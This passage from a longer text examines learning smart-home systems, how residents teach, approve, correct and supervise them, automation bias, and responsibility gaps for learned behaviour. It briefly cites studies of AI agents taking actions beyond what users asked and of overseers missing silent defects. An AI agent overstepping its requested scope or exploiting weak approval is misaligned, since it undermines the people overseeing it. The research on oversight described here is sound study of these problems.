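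Overrides also have problems as data. Yang and Newman (2013), in *Learning from a Learning Thermostat*, interviewed 23 people in 19 American households that had installed the first Nest thermostat, and ten of the households kept diaries for three weeks. When one participant turned the temperature down for a visiting daughter who was pregnant and disliked the heat, the thermostat learned this as a new routine. Another kept pressing the button that meant "still at home" whenever the thermostat wrongly treated the house as empty. When the thermostat later stopped detecting real absences, this participant suspected that the button presses had caused it, and only months afterwards blamed the thermostat's position on the wall.

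Some participants began to manage what they taught the thermostat. One erased a chaotic first schedule and then allowed no more than three adjustments a day. Another entered the schedule by hand so that the thermostat wouldn't learn from family members whose settings this participant considered too high or too low. Nine participants thought the thermostat remembered their settings well enough, and many of them had regular routines or liked a steady temperature. Eight thought the learning worked badly. Most of the main users were well-off men with technical skills, so other households might have fared worse.

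Yang and Newman suggest letting users flag exceptions for the software to ignore, but they note that people may not know at the time whether a change is exceptional. A visiting daughter, for example, may stay for a weekend or move back in. Google's *Disable learning for the temperature schedule* explains that switching off learning leaves the existing schedule in place, so what the thermostat learned during her visit could still affect the house.

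### Learning from behaviour the system has shaped

Once a controller starts to act, its records no longer show what residents would have done without it. Suppose a resident usually comes home at six, but the controller predicts five and warms the house by then. The resident starts to leave work a little earlier, and the records then match the prediction, partly because the prediction changed the resident's behaviour. Likewise, a resident who finds the house cold at five may start to stay later at the office, and the controller will record the house as empty again.

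Missing overrides are harder to spot. If the heating always comes on before the resident gets up, the records don't reveal whether the resident would have switched it on. The software can learn this only by occasionally doing something different and recording what the resident does, which was the purpose of the dim light. Such tests can inconvenience people, so a household might reasonably want to be asked first.

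Yang and Newman's participants provide a likely example. One had found the old thermostat so confusing that she wore a sweatshirt indoors in summer instead of changing the air conditioning. With the Nest, people could adjust the temperature from a phone or, in one case, from an iPad beside the bed on a freezing morning. They made many adjustments for comfort, and the thermostat built its schedule from them. Yang and Newman think people with an awkward thermostat might have put up with a less comfortable schedule. The easier control changed what people did, and the Nest then made some of those changes permanent, which may have used more energy, though the study did not measure how much.

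### Learning from many homes

A thermostat fresh from the box has no records of its new house. The company can start it with numbers fitted to other houses and let the local records gradually take over. A simple way to do this is a weighted average:

$$\text{estimate} = \frac{n}{n+k}\,(\text{this house}) + \frac{k}{n+k}\,(\text{similar houses})$$

Here $n$ is the number of nights of local records, and $k$ is how many local nights the company thinks the other houses' average is worth. Suppose similar houses need 60 minutes to warm up, and this one has needed 90 on each of its first five nights. With $k$ at 15, the estimate is 67.5 minutes, so the house won't be warm by six. After 45 such nights, the estimate rises to 82.5. Giving the average this much weight is sensible because the first five nights might have fallen in a cold snap, but a household in an unusual house will have several weeks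 of chilly mornings.

Pooling is most useful for rare events. A single house may go through one severe storm a year, while ten thousand houses in different places provide many examples. Pooling also spreads mistakes, because an error in the shared model reaches every house at the next update.

It also lets the company run a new kind of experiment. The company could set $D$ at 2.40 in half of the homes and at 5.40 in the other half, then count the overrides. The result would show which price produces fewer complaints, but not which price is fair to the people who never complain, whose silence would now count across thousands of homes.

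There is little public evidence on how companies learn across homes. *Intelligent energy system* (2013), a patent application, describes a home controller that compares what it has learned from the occupants with reference systems developed over time in similar climates, then uses the result to run the heating, lighting and windows. Because it is a patent application, it is weak evidence that the idea worked in anyone's home.

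### Language models that choose the action

Some recent systems give a language model, trained on large amounts of text, a list of the devices in the home and let it work out the commands. They don't use the probability or the price.

*Leveraging LLMs for Efficient and Personalized Smart Home Automation* (Yu, Choi and colleagues, 2026) presents IoTGPT, an agent that uses a language model to control devices in a home. Given "make the bedroom ready for sleep", the model first breaks the request into smaller tasks, such as adjusting the air conditioner and dimming the sleep light. It then turns each task into commands that the devices accept, leaving gaps for values such as the temperature. Finally, it fills the gaps using the user's stored preferences, or uses cautious defaults and marks them for checking. The user reviews the whole proposal once and can change it.

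IoTGPT learns by saving to a memory outside its language model. It saves smaller tasks and their commands for reuse, so it doesn't have to call the model each time. It also saves preferences as properties of the room, so if "cool" has meant 22 °C on the air conditioner, it can aim for a similar temperature with a fan. The user's edits update both the saved tasks and the saved preferences. Approving a proposal without reading it probably teaches the agent much the same as checking every line. In a study with 15 participants, Yu and colleagues found that IoTGPT reduced mental workload compared with existing approaches.

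An engineer who wants to know why Mozer's furnace came on can look up the price of misery, but a language model has no such number. It learns what a bedroom ready for sleep is like from text that other people wrote about bedrooms, and any balance between comfort and electricity is implicit in that text and in the developers' instructions.

How well these agents carry out requests is easier to measure. *SMH-Bench* (2026) tested 13 language models on 1,100 tasks in simulated homes, the largest with 135 devices. The best model succeeded on about 85 per cent of tasks on average. On tasks that called for a standing automation, such as turning on the hallway lights whenever a sensor detects motion, it succeeded 64 to 71 per cent of the time, depending on how the test was run. These automations resemble the if-then rules that people also get wrong. Stronger models released since then would probably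 score higher. However, the test can only score requests that have a right answer, so it can't measure how well an agent handles two people who disagree about the bedroom window.

### Who decided what is appropriate

The formula for a cold arrival assumes that people want to walk into a warm house, because $D$ is greater than zero only if they do. Kuijer and Giaccardi list this among the assumptions made by designers of smart thermostats, along with the assumptions that daily life is predictable and that homes should never fall below 16 °C. When a thermostat switches on the heating "when appropriate", they argue, people at the company have already decided during development what appropriate means, and the residents who feel the result had no part in that decision.

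Kuijer and Giaccardi use the history of heating in Britain to show how such assumptions arise. A coal fire went out by itself at night, but gas could flow at any hour, and over the decades people came to accept heating while they slept or were out. Design guidelines for social housing in 1961 still assumed that the heating would be off at night, while a recent eco-label for thermostats accepts homes that never drop below 16 °C. They admit that parts of this account are speculative, since nobody tracked how the habit spread. Still, the history suggests that the 16 °C floor a resident might set in the example home is partly a product of earlier heating systems.

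A more recent example is the link between the Nest thermostat and a sleep-tracking wristband. When the wristband detected sleep, the thermostat lowered the bedroom temperature to a supposedly ideal level, between 18.3 and 22.2 °C. This range comes from health recommendations that other researchers dispute. A resident who likes to sleep in a cold room can turn the dial but has no way to challenge the recommendation.

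Co-performance is an alternative to the idea of a device that gets everything right by itself. In this view, the device and the people heat the home together, with different abilities, and both learn from doing it. A thermostat can keep a boiler running all night, while a person who feels cold can also shut the door or put on a jumper. Since people remain the judges of the result, this view holds that designers should leave room for the division of work to change after the product is sold. One option is to hand some decisions back to residents, as in a prototype thermostat that shares the decision of when to heat with them.

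New generations of a product carry lessons from how people used the old one, but at present a small number of professionals choose those lessons for a very large number of homes. Co-performance describes this imbalance well but is less helpful on what to do about it, since the paper offers a vocabulary and a research agenda but no tests of its ideas.

Residents of a home with a learning system may end up doing most of the adapting. In *Learning Systems versus Future Everyday Domestic Life*, Viaene, Kuijer and Funk (2021) explored that risk by imagining homes in 2030, on ordinary days and on days when the routine breaks down. In one scenario, a resident with an unexpected day off stops the alarm and closes the blinds, then gets up to use the bathroom, and the system may treat that as the start of the day. In another, the resident comes home early on a hot afternoon, the system starts to cool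 the house rapidly, and the resident goes out again five minutes later. People who live with such a system might find it simpler to keep regular hours.

These scenarios are invented, and four other design researchers then criticised them, so they show what could go wrong but not how often it does. Viaene and colleagues think learning is useful for finding slow patterns that people overlook, such as a weekly grocery order that includes food the household no longer eats. One of the four researchers suggested that on unusual days the system could ask the resident what to do. That would involve the resident in the decision again, if somebody can find a way to stop people ignoring the questions.

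## What happens to the people who are meant to oversee it

A home system that prompts its residents for a decision on unusual days still needs residents who read the prompt and know the answer. Designers of learning systems leave people four jobs: teaching the system, approving its actions beforehand, correcting them afterwards, and supervising it so they can step in when it fails. In the example home, one resident could do all four in a day. They might turn up the dial at breakfast, tap "yes" on a phone prompt to close the blinds, reopen them at lunch for the plants, and be the only adult awake when the door lock fails to bolt at night.

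People tend to oversee these systems less well over time, partly because a system that mostly works gives them little reason to pay attention. How much this matters depends on how many errors they would have caught otherwise.

### How many errors a person catches

A person corrects an error only by noticing it, judging it rightly and acting in time. Let $p_n$ be the chance that somebody notices an error, $p_j$ the chance that they then judge it rightly, and $p_a$ the chance that they then act in time. The share of errors they correct is

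$$p_n \times p_j \times p_a$$

Suppose the products in the home take 200 actions a day and 1 per cent of them are wrong, or two a day. With chances of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, residents correct 0.336 of the errors, or about a third. In a 30-day month they would correct about 20 errors and leave about 40 uncorrected. These figures are illustrative and were not measured in a real home, but they show how three fairly high chances can multiply to a low one.

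The share can never be larger than the smallest of the three chances. If the lock fails to bolt at three in the morning, the chance that anyone notices may be 5 per cent. A quicker way to lock the door from a phone could not then raise the share above 5 per cent, but a loud alarm could, because it would make someone more likely to notice.

### The teacher

Anyone who adjusts a learning thermostat is also teaching it. They see a temperature and perhaps a schedule, and must judge how each adjustment will affect what the software learns. The Nest owners whom Yang and Newman interviewed in 2012 often could not judge this. One, who lived with two other people, wondered how the thermostat handled adjustments from several people and whether hourly changes would confuse it. Another deleted some temporary changes from the schedule, after which the thermostat seemed to stop learning. After nine months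 this owner was entering every setting by hand and thought the failure was "probably my fault".

The people who teach these systems can adjust, delete and start again, but they have no good way to check what the software has learned, and they lose interest. One owner saw from the thermostat's record of past use that the air conditioner was running ten or more hours a day, and raised the setting by one degree, which cut the running time to six or seven hours. Yang and Newman thought that savings came largely from owners who kept checking the record like this. But once most owners had settled on a schedule, they paid less attention to it and to the record, so a poor schedule could easily stay in place.

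Yang and Newman noticed that people wanted to understand the thermostat only when something went wrong. They therefore suggested giving small explanations while people are already using the product. For example, when somebody turns the dial, the display could show that the new setting will apply every Tuesday. Their interviews are now dated, and a resident who uses the Suggestions setting on the newest Nest instead has to approve changes.

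### The approver

An approver sees a short message, must judge whether the proposed action fits the situation, and answers yes or no. Amazon has shown how a company can reduce this work. HotHardware's *Alexa Can Now Automatically Act On Hunches* recounts that in 2018 Amazon introduced Hunches, a feature of its voice assistant, Alexa, that learns a customer's habits. If the kitchen light is still on after the usual hour, Alexa offers to turn it off.

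Grossman (2020), in *Enable Alexa to Proactively Act on Hunches Without Customers Needing to Ask*, told manufacturers that customers could now let Alexa act without asking first. When it inferred that a customer was out or in bed, Alexa could turn off lights or set the thermostat to the temperature the customer preferred for those times. HotHardware also lists smart locks among the devices, and a wrong inference about a lock is more serious than one about a light.

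Hunches makes suggestions by default, but customers have to choose automatic action, according to Amazon's *Turn Hunches for Your Smart Home Devices On or Off*. The app for Honeywell Home thermostats helps customers know what they have chosen. When they start to create a temperature schedule, they learn that this will switch Hunches off, so only one of the two controls the heating at a time.

In 2022 Amazon estimated that predictive and proactive features started more than 30 per cent of smart home interactions without the customer saying anything. That figure includes Routines, many of which customers set up themselves, so it does not measure how often a learned action has replaced a question to the customer.

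In *Towards an Active Predictive Relation by Reconceptualizing a Vacuum Robot*, Guo and Smit (2022) worked with four owners of robot vacuums and two experts to explore how a product should move from asking to acting. The participants kept diaries for four days and then imagined a vacuum that could also draw on what happens in other people's homes. In one scenario, the robot detects that its owner is smoking and asks whether to clean the floor. An expert from a robotics company suggested that it should ask politely at first and act with more initiative once the owner has accepted several times.

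Participants wanted to be able to argue with the robot vacuum's decisions and to dismiss it easily. They also disliked the idea of it justifying itself by comparing them with other users. Nobody built the vacuum, so participants were reacting to a concept.

The weak point in the expert's plan is that it counts acceptances. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners give permissions to AI agents, warns that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving rather than growing trust. A product that counts every "yes" as trust would therefore gain independence fastest in the homes where people read its requests least.

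Most of the evidence on how people treat such prompts comes from AI agents that work on computers, but their prompts are much like those in a smart-home app. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) asked 16 users of AI agents about their habits. Only 3 read permission prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) draws on 290 user reports about agents that work with files, and finds that the user's review contributed to the problem in 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without prompts, which some people do to avoid answering hundreds of them in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files, so reading it carefully would not have helped much. User reports are a poor guide to how often approval works, because few people write one when a prompt prevents a mistake.

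*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested whether people oversee an AI agent better if they decide in advance what it may do. The 113 participants, none with a professional software background, each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused every action, and a second relied on a model that reviewed the actions. The third first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four consequences, such as spending money or deleting something.

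People who wrote rules blocked 20.1 percentage points fewer of the overreaching actions than people who approved every action (95 per cent confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1), and 14.5 points fewer than the model. Of their 140 rules, 114 were "ask", which put the decision off until a prompt appeared. They let 148 overreaching actions through, and had approved 133 of those themselves when prompted. The 35 people in this group faced seven such actions each, so the 148 were about 60 per cent of the total. By the same arithmetic, the people who approved every action let about 40 per cent through.

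Yan's three groups differed in several ways, so the experiment cannot show why the rule-writers approved more, and participants did not risk real money. But it is evidence against the popular remedy of showing people fewer prompts in the hope that they will read them better. The rule-writers saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18 and still did worse. Similarly, a resident who sets the front door to "ask" has postponed the decision, perhaps to a moment when they are busy.

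### The corrector

A corrector sees what the system has done, must judge whether it was a mistake, and can undo it, work around it or switch the feature off. In spring 2022, Van Beek and colleagues toured 11 Dutch homes with heat pumps and asked residents to re-enact their routines, to find moments when the house did something the residents found inappropriate.

It can be hard to judge whether a resident or the system is right. One resident, here called Louise, wanted the heating lower whenever she went out. Her house was well insulated and slow to warm, so a short drop might have saved little energy, and keeping the temperature steady was defensible. She also felt constant draughts while the display rated everything "good" and the ventilation stayed on medium. She was the better judge of the draughts, because the system did not measure what she felt.

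Many residents had stopped trying to correct the system and worked around it instead. In one home, the bedroom fans sometimes started loudly at night to adjust the temperature, and the couple would press the buttons and go back to sleep. Their hot water system heated one tank every 24 hours, so the family of six planned who could shower on which day. In another home, the automatic light in the scullery stayed off when there was some daylight, even though the room was too dark to see in, so the family fitted a blind to darken the light sensor. They also found a web page meant for engineers where they could quieten the ventilation for a while.

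Van Beek and colleagues regard such conflicts as opportunities for residents and buildings to adjust to one another, and think designers should not try to remove them all. That view fits the scullery blind, but it is generous about the evening when the youngest child in the family of six had a cold shower. Residents also do not see that their workarounds hide faults. Once the blind is up, the light comes on as it should, and the company that installed it has no reason to investigate. The researchers set out to find conflicts in a small number of homes, so they cannot tell how common these are.

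People can also overcorrect. One participant in Yang and Newman's diary study was working at home when the house reached about 80 °F (27 °C), because the thermostat had detected no movement and treated the house as empty. The owner switched off the feature, but still walked past the thermostat once an hour for the next six hours to be safe. A week later the air conditioning ran all day with nobody home. The owner regretted the change but did not reverse it, expecting the feature to go wrong again.

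When the thermostat failed to detect that a house was empty, the error was harder to catch than when it wrongly treated an occupied house as empty, because nobody was home to feel the cold air. These missed absences wasted energy in four of the ten households that kept diaries. One owner took several days, during the hottest week, to discover that the thermostat had stopped detecting when the house was empty.

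The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of suggestions. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions that carried an AI label if correcting them took extra work, or if they had a favourable attitude to AI. This is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output without enough checking. If a resident has to open an app and find a menu to reopen the blinds, the blinds will often stay shut, and the software may treat that as agreement.

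### The supervisor

A supervisor watches a system that is nearly always right, must judge whether something unusual is a failure, and can take over. Operators of power stations have this job, and so did the safety driver in the self-driving test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic explanation of why the job is hard. It is mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft.

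The argument is that designers see human operators as unreliable and try to replace them, but leave them the tasks the designers cannot work out how to automate. This gives operators an arbitrary collection of tasks, typically watching the automatic controls and taking over if they fail, and automation makes both of these harder.

Taking over requires skill, and skill fades without practice. An experienced operator brings a plant to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots and swings around the target. An experienced operator who has only watched for a long time may become inexperienced again. The operator also needs to know what the plant is doing. Operators who ran plants by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but someone who has to step in suddenly can't do that. Since something has probably gone wrong, the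 job also takes more skill than usual.

Bainbridge cites research from 1950 showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Managers can make operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. No amount of attention will help if a company installs a computer because it makes better and faster decisions than the operator. Bainbridge calls monitoring such a computer "an impossible task", because the operator cannot check its decisions as they happen and can only judge whether they seem acceptable.

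A good controller can also hide a fault by compensating for it. Suppose the heat pump in the example home slowly loses refrigerant. The controller runs it for longer and uses the backup heater more, so the room stays at 20 °C. The resident notices nothing until the coldest night of the year, when the heat pump and backup heater together can no longer keep the room warm. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, and to monitor for unusual changes in whatever they control.

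By the same reasoning, Bainbridge recommends that a system shut a process down automatically if doing so is simple and cheap. Operators should run the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on a simulator. If a person has to check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should make them by methods and at a speed the person can follow, even if this is less efficient. The most successful systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators rarely have to step in. A household can hardly be expected to train, but it could practise by running the heating by hand for a weekend each autumn.

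Bainbridge relied on earlier studies rather than a new experiment, but recent research on AI agents fits her argument. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people who had seen the agent fail checked its later work more carefully, but the effect appeared short-lived. They checked less when the stakes were low, when time was limited, or when the code was too long or unfamiliar to inspect efficiently.

Hidden faults are worse than visible ones. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They missed silent defects and still felt confident, because they ran generic checks that were not designed to reveal what might be wrong.

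The model can include this loss of attention. Suppose a better system halves the errors in the home from two a day to one, and residents then notice only 30% of them instead of 60%. Uncorrected errors fall from about 1.33 a day to 0.83. The household is better off, but the gain is a quarter smaller than it would have been if the residents had stayed as alert. The greater danger is a rare and serious failure, because the residents are now half as likely to notice it.

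### When the overseer makes things worse, and what helps

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Oversight can make a system less accurate, because a person who can undo errors can also undo correct actions. In the illustrative home, 198 of the 200 daily actions are right. If residents wrongly reverse one in 200 of the correct actions, they add about one error a day, while their corrections remove only two-thirds of one. They improve the result only if they wrongly reverse fewer than about one in 295. Many reversals at home cannot be wrong because they express a preference, such as wanting a dimmer light. The calculation above applies where there is a fact to get right, such as whether a window is closed or a scan shows an injury.

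*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people missed inaccurate outputs, and other research in which human oversight itself introduced inaccuracy and bias. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) cites a randomised study from 2023 in which 40 clinicians looked for ruptured knee ligaments on scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5 per cent of the errors they made with AI assistance. The figure covers only those errors, so it does not show that the AI made the clinicians less accurate overall.

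The main reply is that these results depend on who is checking and under what conditions. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four used experts on tasks that fitted their work. Five of the nine recruited people from an online marketplace for small paid jobs and had them judge things in which they had no stake or expertise, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. Such experiments probably overstate the problem for professionals. Residents fall somewhere in between, because they have a strong interest in their own home but usually no training in heat pumps.

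*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) adopts four conditions for an effective overseer from earlier work by Sterz and colleagues. The overseer must have the power to intervene, know enough to see when to do so, be in a fit state (not exhausted, for example), and want to do the job properly.

Lack of time can keep even experts from checking an AI's work effectively. In workshops, psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 test answers, less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check everything, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about learning where the AI tended to award undeserved points and checking there, or concentrating on borderline cases. The workshops recorded only what participants thought of these approaches, so they don't show which one catches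 the most errors.

A system's accuracy is a poor guide to how much checking it needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 points. To reach 76 per cent reliability, one needed human review at a rate of 39.2 per cent and the other at 29.6 per cent. An organisation that plans its staffing from accuracy alone could leave its reviewers with a third more work than it expected.

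Gaube and colleagues also propose dividing the job. One person can step in on individual outputs as they appear, developers can study the system's behaviour over days or weeks, and someone else can enforce the legal and contractual rules. This would help with the heat pump that is losing refrigerant. An engineer who compares this winter's electricity use with last winter's has a good chance of finding the leak, which the resident would almost certainly miss despite walking past the thermostat every day.

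None of this helps people who lack the authority to act. Gaube and colleagues warn of an illusion of control when an organisation makes people responsible for preventing harm but doesn't give them the means to do it. Nine of the eleven households in van Beek's study rented their homes, and landlords or their technical partners had chosen the systems. One tenant had been told to leave the thermostat alone, and controlled the temperature by opening and closing the windows.

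## Who is responsible when learned behaviour causes harm

If a house is cold and the tenant isn't allowed to touch the thermostat, nobody would blame the tenant. The landlord, the firm that maintains the heat pump and the company behind the heating software are better candidates for blame. But each can point to the others, and the software company can add that none of its staff programmed the decision that went wrong. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, where it seems unfair to blame anyone for a harm because nobody had enough control or knowledge.

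A cold house is a minor harm. Suppose instead that the front door lock in the example home learns from the family's comings and goings when to unlock itself. One afternoon it opens for a thief carrying a resident's stolen phone. The thief is guilty, but the family will also want to know who is responsible for the lock opening.

### Matthias's argument

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that with machines that learn, the answer may be nobody. The argument runs as follows.

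1. People are responsible for something only if they controlled it, which means that they knew the relevant facts and could freely choose between alternatives.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody usually has that control. The manual specifies what the machine will do, so an operator who follows it accepts responsibility for the results. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible. Someone who burns down the house with a candle is at fault, unless the candle exploded.
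3. No manual can specify what a machine that learns in use will do, because that depends on the people and situations it meets after the sale.
4. Such a machine will make mistakes, because it learns by trial and error, and its maker cannot remove them beforehand. Nobody can look up what a neural network has learned. Engineers can only give it test cases and watch the output.
5. Supervisors cannot catch every mistake either. The machine may have more information than they do or act too fast, like a program that runs 16 lifts in a 90-storey building. Sometimes a supervisor would defeat the purpose, as with software that diagnoses cancer where there is no pathologist.
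6. Society will not give up these machines, because simpler ones cannot do the same work.

Some of the harms that learning machines cause will be outside anyone's control, and it would be unjust to blame the maker or operator for them. In one of Matthias's examples, a learning lift strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer might be able to prove that the lift will eventually reach the shortest possible waiting times, but could not have predicted this wait.

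Nobody can read what a large neural network has learned, but people can read some other learned controllers. An engineer could read all nine numbers in the Indiana heating controller, for example. Companies can also choose whether a product learns in use. They can train and test a model, then sell a version that stays the same until the next update. Matthias thinks useful machines must learn as they work, and gives the example of a week-long conference that changes the traffic to one floor. A building manager could instead enter the conference in a calendar, so the machine could adjust without learning.

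Matthias also draws too sharp a contrast with older software, claiming that people can always find and fix an error in a conventional program and can rightly hold the programmer responsible for it. Large programs have many programmers, which makes it harder to hold one of them responsible, and people struggled to debug even five household rules.

### The reply that people chose to build it

The most doubtful step in Matthias's argument concerns control. Matthias accepts that a manufacturer can know the statistics, such as that 97 per cent of lifts run close to their best, but objects that this is no guarantee against a particular error. Responsibility may not require such a guarantee. A company that has sold 100,000 locks, each of which opens wrongly once in 10,000 days, should expect ten wrong openings a day. It cannot know which locks will open wrongly, but it chose to sell them and could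 have known how many errors to expect.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, similarly argue that someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin has to answer for the result and cannot blame the coin. Matthias concedes in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling learning lifts without advertising the dangers, but he treats this as a separate matter, though it is probably the main one for the family with the open door.

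*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) explains how the philosophers Simpson and Müller developed the reply further. Bridges sometimes collapse although everyone took reasonable precautions, and society accepts that nobody is to blame. Simpson and Müller would treat learning machines the same way, provided that the machines reduce the total risk and designers minimise the risk to each person involved. In their view, as long as engineers keep failures as rare as is technically feasible, a harm for which nobody is to blame is not a moral problem.

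Santoni de Sio and Mecacci accept that some such harms are tolerable, but think the comparison with bridges assumes what it should prove. Engineers have long had standards of reasonable care for bridges, but the dispute is about whether anyone can set them for learning software. If engineers decide what is feasible, they may honestly conclude that they did all they could when a court or the public would have expected more. For this reason, courts in medical negligence cases have moved away from relying only on the profession's own opinion.

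The reply still works against Matthias in the case of the lock. Phones get stolen, and a company that lets a phone open a door can foresee that thieves will use one. The reply is weaker when the harm comes from a combination that no company designed, such as when one company's heater causes another's automatic window to open. Each company may have tested its own product thoroughly without finding that the combination could let a thief in.

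### Four things that can go missing

Matthias was concerned with blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think that learned systems, and complicated organisations generally, can undermine three other kinds of responsibility too.

| Gap | What goes missing | An example from a home |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame, given what they knew, intended and controlled | Nobody at the three companies could have foreseen the open window |
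| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their actions to one another | A resident cannot tell a partner why the door was unlocked |
| Public accountability | Officials' ability to explain decisions to the public | A housing authority cannot tell tenants how software chose their heating hours |
| Active responsibility | People's awareness of a duty to prevent harm, and the ability and will to act on it | An engineer measures how many key turns the lock saves and never asks who else might get in |

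Learning is only one cause of these gaps. Long before learned software, large companies and government departments caused harms with no clear culprit, because many people each contributed a little. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands. Learned software adds contributors, since a single car may depend on its maker, two software companies, data from other drivers, a standards body and a licensing agency. It also adds steps that none of them can explain.

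Because of this division, a single remedy is unlikely to be enough. Explainable software might show the resident the next morning why the door opened, which helps with accountability but would not have kept the thief out. A fund that pays victims regardless of fault helps the family but gives nobody a reason to improve the lock. Companies that can easily afford the payments may change little.

The gap in active responsibility overlaps with the gap in culpability more than it appears to in the table. If the engineer should have asked who else might get in, it is fair to blame the engineer, or the manager who never allowed time for the question. Many apparent gaps in culpability may close once somebody looks at what people should have done earlier.

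### When the nearest person takes the blame

People can also be too quick to blame someone. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that folds up in a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone protects the machine instead, because the operator absorbs the blame despite having had little control over what happened. The public comes to see the technology as sound and the operator as the faulty part.

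Elish's first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water and switched off the remaining pumps, which made the accident much worse. Newspapers reported that human error was the main cause. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. Managers had also known for weeks about the clogged filter that started the trouble, and had chosen not to shut down the reactor to deal with it.

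In 2009 an Air France flight from Brazil crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the tubes that the aircraft's instruments rely on, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots did not understand the situation in time. Airbus knew the tubes could ice up and had begun to replace them, but had not yet replaced those on this plane. Under the certification rules, an autopilot works correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so any failure during the handover counts as the pilot's.

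Blame does not always fall on the operator. In the 1980s a computerised radiotherapy machine, the Therac-25, gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the press reported a computer mistake. Elish notes that investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer when the public heard of it, and that the technicians could hardly have known that anything was wrong. Operators are most at risk of blame just after a publicised accident, when people can see who was running the machine but not how it was designed.

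These are a few well-known accidents, seen largely through American news coverage, so they don't show how often operators take undeserved blame. The operators at Three Mile Island did switch off the pumps, but Elish argues that their share of the blame was larger than their share of the control. That difference is hard to measure.

The same thing can happen in a house. If the lock sends the message "Front door unlocked" and the thief arrives ten minutes later, the company can say that the resident had time to respond. The notification costs the company almost nothing, and it moves some of the blame onto a resident who may have been in a meeting and not seen it.

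### Meaningful human control

One proposal for keeping responsibility from disappearing or landing on the wrong person is to design systems for "meaningful human control". Campaigners and diplomats discussing autonomous weapons demanded such control before anyone had defined it well. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven defined it using a theory of free will by the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza, which holds that people are responsible for an action if it comes from a decision process that responds to reasons and that they have accepted as their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the decision process to include machines, and derive two conditions.

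The tracking condition requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. This can be tested by asking what the system would have done if the facts had been different. In a well-known example, software learned to tell photographs of wolves from those of huskies by looking for snow, because most of the wolves stood in snow. It would therefore have labelled a husky in snow as a wolf.

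The lock fails in the same way. It was meant to keep certain people out, but it responded to the phone's location. For two years it opened for the right people because the phone was always in a resident's pocket. It would also have opened for anyone else carrying the phone.

The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do, how it may affect the world, and that others may rightly hold them to account for it. Suppose the engineers of a smart lock know that a stolen phone will open the door, but assume that customers are responsible for their own phones. The customers accept that they are responsible for their home's security, but believe that the lock recognises them rather than their phones. The condition is not met, because the necessary understanding is split between the two groups and no one person has all of it.

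Responsibility can also come from an earlier choice. Drunk drivers may have no proper control at the moment of a crash, but they are responsible because they chose to drink and drive. Likewise, an owner who switched the lock to automatic, or a manager who approved its release, may be responsible for harm the lock causes later, even if neither of them did anything at the time.

Under this definition, having a person in the loop is not enough, because someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on controls very little. It isn't always necessary either, since a driverless car that cannot deal with pedestrians might still be under meaningful control in a lane that pedestrians cannot enter. Control also doesn't make a system good. If a commander knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war, the weapon is under human control and the commander is guilty.

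The definition has limits when used to judge products. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not settle whose reasons are relevant, which is a problem when two residents of a house disagree, or how reliably a system must respond to those reasons. A company could also satisfy the tracing condition on paper by having an informed engineer sign each release. If that engineer cannot stop a release, the engineer only replaces the customer as the crumple zone, taking the blame without having control.

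### Tempe: several people could have prevented it

Road accidents are a better test of these ideas than imaginary burglaries, because investigators have established in detail who did what. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) described the sequence of events in its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

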